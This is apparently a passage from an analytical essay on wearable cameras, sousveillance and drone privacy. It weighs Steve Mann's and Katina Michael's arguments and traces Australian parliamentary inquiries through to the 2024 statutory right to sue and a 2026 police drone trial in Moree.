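Most of Mann's reasons do not apply to recording a stranger on a bench. She has not installed cameras while forbidding other people's, so she is not a hypocrite. She has no power that a recording could keep in check, and she is not negotiating anything with the wearer that a recording might help settle.

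Mann has a separate argument that does address the stranger being filmed. In *Eye Am a Camera* he called his glass "the least privacy-invasive camera", because it sits where there was already an eye. People designed skirts and venetian blinds to block views from eye level, while a camera on a pole can film down onto balconies and through windows from an angle nobody expected. This is a fair point about what a camera can record, but it doesn't cover what happens to the picture. The stranger expects a passer-by to glance at her and forget, not to keep an exact copy that he can search, enlarge and send to other people.

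Mann partly met this objection by limiting his strongest claim to personal use. He argued that using a camera to help someone with Alzheimer's disease remember, or someone with poor eyesight read, should always count as fair use if the wearer does not distribute the images. A bystander has much less to fear from such a camera than from one whose images are published, but can't tell which is which. The wearer may not know exactly what the device keeps either. Mann said his own glass was not a recording device, yet it retained images of the incident at McDonald's because the damage stopped it from overwriting them.

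He also defended recording as self-protection. Shops install cameras to protect merchandise, he wrote, and people are worth at least as much as merchandise. This would justify filming the stranger in case she turned out to be an attacker. Shops use the same reasoning to film every customer in case one steals, and for the stranger there is little difference between the two.

Another of Mann's papers for the symposium compared recording to a contract. He suggested that if a shop films its customers but forbids them to make their own recording, a court should refuse to admit the shop's footage as evidence. The rule would put real pressure on shops, but it gives bystanders very little protection from people wearing cameras. A wearer who doesn't stop a bystander from filming him complies with the rule, so he can film her without her consent because she is free to buy a camera and film him.

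Mann does have a word for recording with only one side's consent, "univeillance". *In a Veillance Society, can we resist dataveillance of our selves?* (2014), from the British seminar series DATA-PSST, applied it to somebody who films others without their consent on a phone or glasses. The organisers asked participants whether they wanted to live in such a society. That question is closer to the Michaels' concerns than to Mann's, since giving more people cameras would not answer it.

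According to the University of Toronto's *Mann argues for right to sousveillance in MIT Technology Review editorial*, Mann co-sponsored a proposal in the New York State Assembly, the Mann-Wassell Law, to give personal sousveillance the same legal recognition as surveillance. Equal recognition would be a sensible answer to restaurant staff who attack a customer's camera, but it would not settle a dispute between two customers, because they are not disagreeing about the restaurant's privileges.

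### Where Mann and Michael meet

Michael takes Mann's concern about power seriously, and the two wrote about it together in the 2016 article by Ferenbok and colleagues. They differ more clearly over what should happen as cameras get closer to the body.

In April 2013, shortly before Google Glass reached its first users, the University of Wollongong's media unit published an item by Hayes and Michael (2013) in which Michael warned that an "Uberveillance" society was approaching fast. She predicted that the next wave of devices might include always-on implantable cameras. In 2015 she recalled that she and M.G. Michael had been thinking in 2009 about how pervasive technologies could intensify uberveillance. On this view, another camera may add to the record made by the cameras already on the wall rather than cancel them out.

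Mann also expected cameras to merge with the body. Michael sees a camera inside the body as a reason for alarm, but Mann thought it strengthened the wearer's right to keep recording. In *Eye Am a Camera* he predicted that people would conceal cameras as they conceal hearing aids. He argued that it would then be unreasonable to challenge a wearer, because removing the camera would violate the wearer's bodily integrity. He also argued that telling a witness not to record would be like destroying evidence.

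Both positions have some merit. A restaurant that tears a seeing aid off a customer's face injures him in a way that confiscating his phone would not. But if a camera is protected because it is hard to remove, manufacturers have an incentive to make every camera hard to remove, and bystanders can no longer ask the wearer to take it off.

Mann came closest to the Michaels' thinking in a chapter first published in 2014 in a book they edited. In the reprinted version, *Veillance*, Mann (2017) built on their idea of uberveillance and again accused businesses of hypocrisy for filming people under "no cameras" signs. He treated integrity as the opposite of hypocrisy, and asked how to resolve the conflict of interest when police cameras hold the only record of police wrongdoing. He also asked whether sousveillance was the answer, or whether centralised dataveillance would turn it into a "corruptible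 uberveillance authority".

The chapter's closing question, about who ends up with the recordings, raises a serious doubt about his own programme. A thousand people with cameras can check a police force if each keeps their own pictures. If all the pictures go to one company or agency, whoever controls the collection can watch both those people and the police. *McVeillance* had measured balance by the number of cameras on each side, which doesn't show who holds the recordings.

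### Camera glasses in 2026

The wearable cameras that Mann predicted are now cheap. According to RMIT's *Wearable cameras seem to be everywhere, but what are the risks?*, the discount chain Kmart sold out of an $89 imitation of Meta's camera glasses in 2026, and people expect Apple to put cameras in its 2027 AirPods earphones. Dana McKay, a technology researcher at RMIT in Melbourne, said that lower prices had helped to "democratise and normalise worn cameras". This fits Ali and Mann's forecast that the devices would spread, but the low price is enough to explain the glasses' sales without their theory of trust.

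McKay thought the main risk was that wearers would record people without their knowledge or consent in places where they expected privacy, including changing rooms and bathrooms. Mann had predicted in *Eye Am a Camera* that people would be allowed to bring cameras into those places. He argued that a ban would be unreasonable and difficult or impossible to enforce, and pointed out that automatic taps, toilets and showers were starting to use camera technology.

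He was right that enforcement would be difficult, since an attendant cannot inspect every pair of glasses. But a rule such as Queensland's ban on recording certain private acts without consent can be worth having even if people sometimes break it undetected. A sensor that only turns on a tap is also a poor precedent for a camera whose owner can keep the pictures.

A light that shows when the glasses are recording, such as the one Meta fits, addresses part of the Michaels' comparison with the private investigator. It helps a bystander who notices it and knows what it means. But it doesn't show her how long the wearer will keep the video or who else will see it, and in a changing room she may notice it too late.

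Face recognition would make the recording more intrusive. The 2013 Wollongong item described Google Glass users storing images so that the device could automatically detect the faces of people in their contact list, who at least knew the wearer. The same technique would let a wearer identify strangers by name, and he could start a file on someone from a photograph taken in passing.

Critics of the new glasses now make a version of Mann's complaint against the wearer. FEM Magazine's *Through the looking glass* described Meta's glasses in terms of a "non-reciprocal gaze" and linked them to colonial anthropologists, who posed Indigenous people against empty backgrounds to classify them by race. In 2012 the man with the glasses was the victim of a restaurant chain's one-sided watching, but a wearer now watches others in the same way whenever the person opposite has no camera and doesn't know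 about his.

The same complaint applies to the manufacturers. Mann (2016) extended his charge of hypocrisy to "smart things" that watch people while revealing very little about themselves. He described opening one device and finding that somebody had ground the numbers off all its chips. Someone wearing company-made glasses is in a similar position if he cannot find out what they record or where they send it. He may know more than the stranger in front of him, but not enough to tell her what will happen to her picture.

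## Drones and the Australian inquiries, 2014 to 2026

Perakslis, Pitt and Michael (2014), in *Drones Humanus*, argued that a person wearing a camera can do a drone's work, including in places a drone can't reach. The article appeared that June as the introduction to a special issue of *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, which Michael edited at the time. It begins with an elderly woman in Christine Perakslis's neighbourhood who was sure that a neighbour was doing something illegal. Perakslis and her husband tried to calm her, but she insisted that they buy her binoculars so she could keep watch.

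By 2014, the authors wrote, she could have ordered the binoculars online and had a drone deliver them to her door. A year later she might replace them with a drone that lands like a bird. It would stall in the air, grip a branch of the neighbour's tree and switch off its motors to save power, so that it could record for a long time. The authors end by arguing that people who wear a recording device all day and send everything to online storage have perhaps become the birdlike drone themselves. They enter other people's homes and workplaces and sit beside them on trains and planes, where they can capture facial expressions and intimate moments.

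The comparison works better for what the camera collects than for how it gets there, because a householder lets a guest in and can ask him to leave, while nobody invited the drone in the tree. But she can ask the guest to stop recording only if she knows he is recording, and he will usually see and hear more than a drone outside her window. The elderly woman is a good example for the argument because she has no authority over her neighbour. Mann's reasons for watching the powerful don't cover her, and she was acting on a suspicion that Perakslis didn't share.

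Drones had already caused problems at the Burning Man festival, many of them over privacy. The authors saw "fragmented, few, or no regulations" while devices were becoming cheaper, more capable and easier to hide. They also wondered whether companies would pay people to behave like drones, and cited Google, which was sending people on foot to photograph Australian landmarks for Street View. The woman with the binoculars might wear a camera to leave her descendants a record of her life, and supplement her pension with income from its footage of other people.

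Their remaining worry was about memory. People who record their lives can check everyone else's stories against the recording and tell a friend, "You were never into jazz." They thought people need to forget some things and embellish others, as the woman did when she left the painful parts out of her stories about the Depression. They also warned that someone who records could omit or distort events, and nobody else would have the material to object. A selection of accurate clips could do both kinds of harm, since it would be literal and could still mislead. All this was speculation except the remark about regulation, which Australian politicians were already looking into.

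### A regulator with no remit for privacy

The Australian inquiry also began with both drones and wearable cameras. In its 2012–13 annual report, the federal privacy regulator named aerial drones and Google Glass as technologies that had caught the community's attention. This passage prompted a House of Representatives committee to open an inquiry, according to the committee's July 2014 report, *Eyes in the sky*, but the committee took up only drones.

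The Parliament of Australia's *Roundtable on drones and privacy* (2014) records a hearing on 28 February 2014 at which the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) described its flight limits. A model aircraft had to stay below 400 feet, at least 30 metres from anyone not involved in the flight and at least three kilometres from an aerodrome. The operator could fly only by day and had to keep the aircraft in sight. Smaller commercial drones flying in those conditions had the same limits. When a committee member asked about privacy, a CASA official said the authority had "absolutely no remit for privacy".

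These limits would have done little to protect the neighbour in *Drones Humanus*. A drone in a tree 35 metres from him, with its operator watching from her porch, could have obeyed all of them and still filmed his face.

By then CASA had approved 79 commercial operators and was assessing another 20. Anyone could buy a four-rotor drone in a shop for about $650. CASA was inclined to give police and fire services somewhat more freedom than businesses. Its director, John McCormick, reasoned that people who kick down doors or run into burning buildings already understand risk. That reasoning is sensible for preventing crashes but a poor guide to privacy, because the police can do more harm with a recording than a real-estate photographer can.

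Witnesses also disagreed about what the privacy problem was. Brad Mason, of an association of certified drone operators, thought it was the data a drone collects, not the machine. Roger Clarke, speaking for the Australian Privacy Foundation, said people also have an interest in not being watched, whether or not anyone collects data. Clarke had the better argument, since a woman who sees a drone over her garden may go indoors without knowing whether it is recording. She may also fail to see it, since Clarke (2014) noted in *Drones and Privacy*, prepared for the hearing, that some drones weighed less than 100 grams.

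Michael is not on that hearing's witness list or among the 94 submitters in the Parliament of Australia's *Submissions received* for the later Senate drone inquiry. There is no known submission or testimony by her, alone or with co-authors, to the other federal, New South Wales or ACT inquiries into drones and privacy.

### Many laws that did not match

The federal Privacy Act did not cover most of the people likely to buy a drone. The Parliament of Australia's *Drones and privacy*, a chapter of the committee's report, explains that the Act exempted individuals acting in their personal or household affairs, businesses with a turnover below $3 million, media organisations and political organisations. The woman with the binoculars could have filmed her neighbour without coming under the Act. Clarke told the committee that the Act was "all but irrelevant to behavioural privacy protection", because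 its designers meant it to protect only data.

State and territory laws filled some of the gap. Four jurisdictions had laws on surveillance devices in general, while the other four had only listening-device laws, which the law professor Des Butler considered unfit for the twenty-first century. People could sometimes sue for trespass, nuisance or breach of confidence, but the courts had developed these claims long before camera drones existed. Butler also pointed out that suing over a breach of privacy exposes people a second time, so some would prefer not to complain.

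The same laws could be too strict for people with a good reason to fly. In some states the act of recording was itself the offence, even if it was inadvertent, so a fire service using a drone to assess damage in a burnt suburb might break the law by filming someone in a back garden. Journalists could commit an offence by doing something that was lawful across the state border. These differences support the complaint in *Drones Humanus* about fragmented rules. Neither the people flying drones nor the people under them could easily find out which rules applied.

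The committee was most uneasy about police use of drones. The law tightly controlled listening devices, but Clarke had found that the federal Surveillance Devices Act allowed police to film without a warrant. This also applied to filming from drones, as long as police did not enter premises without permission. It matters more for drones because they can film yards that an officer on the footpath cannot see. A witness from the Attorney-General's Department conceded that the Act's drafters had been thinking of devices attached to property, and said a review would be useful as the technology developed. The federal and Queensland police said they had no plans to use drones for surveillance. The committee found this reassuring but still wanted a review, because police could change their plans without asking Parliament.

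### Activists over farms

Most of the evidence concerned things that might happen, but animal rights groups had already flown drones over farms without the owners' consent, looking for cruelty and false free-range claims. Although the camera is overhead, this is close to what Mann meant by sousveillance in terms of who holds power, because volunteers were checking on businesses whose conduct customers could not see.

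Geoff Holland, an academic, told the committee that footage from fixed cameras and drones had led to prosecutions, including some over false free-range claims. Deborah Kerr of Australian Pork answered that inspecting farms was a job for regulators. She said many farmers would feel much as homeowners do after a burglary.

The committee thought that unrestricted drone surveillance, whether by activists or law enforcement agencies, was inconsistent with the intent of privacy law. That view is reasonable for a farmer's kitchen, which deserves protection from both. It is less convincing for a shed that supplies supermarkets, because activists have a public reason to look there and, unlike the police, cannot arrest anyone for what they find.

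### Six recommendations and a late reply

The committee reported in July 2014, but the Australian Government (2016) did not table its response until 1 December 2016. By then it had missed the committee's suggested dates for a new privacy law and a public review.

| The committee's recommendation | The government's response |
|---|---|
| Consult drone users outside aviation, such as photographers, farmers and the media | Agreed |
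| Add privacy information to CASA's safety pamphlet for drone sellers | Agreed |
| Consider a law by July 2015 against intrusion on people's seclusion or private affairs, perhaps through a new right to sue | Opposed a new right to sue |
| Start work with the states on uniform surveillance laws | Noted; the states could change their own laws if necessary |
| Examine police use of drones, including the rules on warrants, and make the rules consistent across the country | Noted; the federal Act was adequate |
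| Publish a joint review of air safety and privacy rules by June 2016 | Noted; separate agencies should review each subject |

The government therefore accepted the proposals for consultation and education but declined to change the law. In its new pamphlet wording, it told people not to record or photograph others without consent because "this may breach state laws". This was sound advice on manners, but its accuracy about the law depended heavily on the word "may", because Clarke had found no general ban on filming people in public in any state or territory.

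In opposing a right to sue, the government argued mainly that it would add to the regulatory burden on business and that people could already use claims such as trespass and nuisance. The committee had heard that those claims were unreliable against drones, but the government did not address that evidence in its response.

The government's answer on police drones was no stronger. It said the Surveillance Devices Act was technologically neutral, so a police drone was subject to the same limits as any other camera. But the committee had objected to those limits, because a rule against entering premises restrains an officer on foot more than one who can fly a camera over the fence.

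### The Senate inquiry

In October 2016, shortly before the government replied to the House committee, the Senate set up its own drone inquiry. Drones had become much more common. CASA counted 1,283 operator certificate holders in February 2018 and estimated that more than 50,000 people flew drones for recreation, according to the Parliament of Australia. Pilots and others reported 151 near-encounters between drones and crewed aircraft in 2017, more than twice the number in 2016.

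Those numbers help explain why the committee concentrated on safety. Its terms of reference mentioned privacy, but it left the privacy questions from the House report to "the ongoing consideration of government", although the government had just declined to act on most of them. Still, Unmanned Airspace, an aviation news site, listed harmonised state privacy laws among the ideas the committee wanted governments to consider, along with registration and education for drone users. In November 2018 the government replied in its *Government Response RPAS UAS regulatory requirements* that regulation had to be proportionate to risk and encourage the industry to grow.

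### A right to sue

The Australian Law Reform Commission first recommended a right to sue for serious invasions of privacy in 2008, and did so again in a 2014 report. The commission said in *The law reform process* that its recommendations would fill "an increasingly conspicuous gap in Australian law". Some people who work with cameras opposed the idea. In *Inquiry into remedies for the serious invasion of privacy in NSW* (2015), a submission to a New South Wales inquiry, the Arts Law Centre of Australia warned that such a right would have a chilling effect on artists.

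Parliament eventually created the right in the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act. The bill passed on 29 November 2024 and received royal assent on 10 December, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Government Response to the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee Report* (2026). People have been able to sue since June 2025.

A plaintiff must show that someone intruded on their seclusion or misused information about them, and that anyone in their position could reasonably have expected privacy. The invasion must be serious, and either intentional or reckless. The court also weighs the claim against other public interests, such as free expression, and journalists are exempt for their professional work.

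This is an improvement for the neighbour in *Drones Humanus*. Intrusion includes watching someone's private activities as well as recording them, so the law now covers the interest that Clarke described in 2014. A drone that sat outside a bedroom window for a week would give the person inside a strong claim, but a single pass over the garden would probably not be serious enough. The right does not depend on the type of device, so it also applies to a guest who secretly records a household with camera glasses. A fire crew that films a resident by accident is unlikely to be liable. Only individuals have the right, so a farming company cannot use it to sue activists.

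The law does less to restrict paid recording. Payment does not in itself make recording unlawful, so a company could still pay people to wear cameras in public. The older Privacy Act might apply to the woman selling footage of her neighbours, because its small-business exemption does not generally cover a business that trades in personal information without consent. None of the inquiries considered friends who use recordings to correct each other's memories. A court could award damages for secretly filming a party, but it could hardly stop a guest from using a recording to correct the host's memory.

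To use the new right, a person has to notice the drone and find out who was flying it, which is difficult if the operator is out of sight. *A Case for Accessible Drone Detection and Sovereign Capability* (2026), a submission to a federal consultation, argued that people need access to drone detection for the right to be of any use to them. Detection that did not also identify the operator would only help them notice the drone.

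### Security in Canberra, surveillance in Moree

The Department of Home Affairs held that consultation on drone security in 2026. Privacy was outside its terms of reference, according to Policy Watchdog Australia's *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs* (2026). The group agreed that aviation-safety rules were not designed for security threats and supported stronger regulation, but it criticised the exclusion of privacy as deliberate.

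There is a case for dealing with security separately from privacy, because keeping drones away from airports and prisons requires different powers from protecting a back garden. But CASA had also left privacy to others in 2014, and the Senate committee had handed it back to the government in 2018, so the worry about fragmented rules remains largely unanswered. The right to sue is national, but people can use it only after the harm is done, and anyone who wants to know beforehand what a drone may film still has to consult several laws.

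The police have begun to do what the House committee feared. In 2026 the New South Wales police were running a drone trial in Moree, a town in the north of the state. Some police statements suggested that the drones would only respond to emergencies and look for missing people. But the Justice and Equity Centre, a legal advocacy organisation, pointed out in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems in Moree* (2026) that statements in March suggested they might also watch public places proactively. The centre thought residents could not judge whether the intrusion was proportionate without knowing what the drones were for.

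A deputy commissioner compared the drones with body-worn video and said any evidence from them would have to comply with the state's Surveillance Devices Act. The centre replied that the Act might have gaps. The comparison with body-worn video is also imperfect, because a drone can follow people through a town without recording anything about the officer steering it. That makes it less useful than a worn camera for holding the police to account.

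The right to sue is unlikely to help much in Moree. It does not apply where police reasonably believe that invading privacy is reasonably necessary for their enforcement work, and a person walking down a street has a weaker expectation of privacy than someone in a bedroom. Limits would have to come from the police or Parliament. In its June submission, the Justice and Equity Centre asked the police to assess the effects on privacy and adopt binding policies that prohibit proactive surveillance. Such a policy would rule out the use that the March statements had left open.
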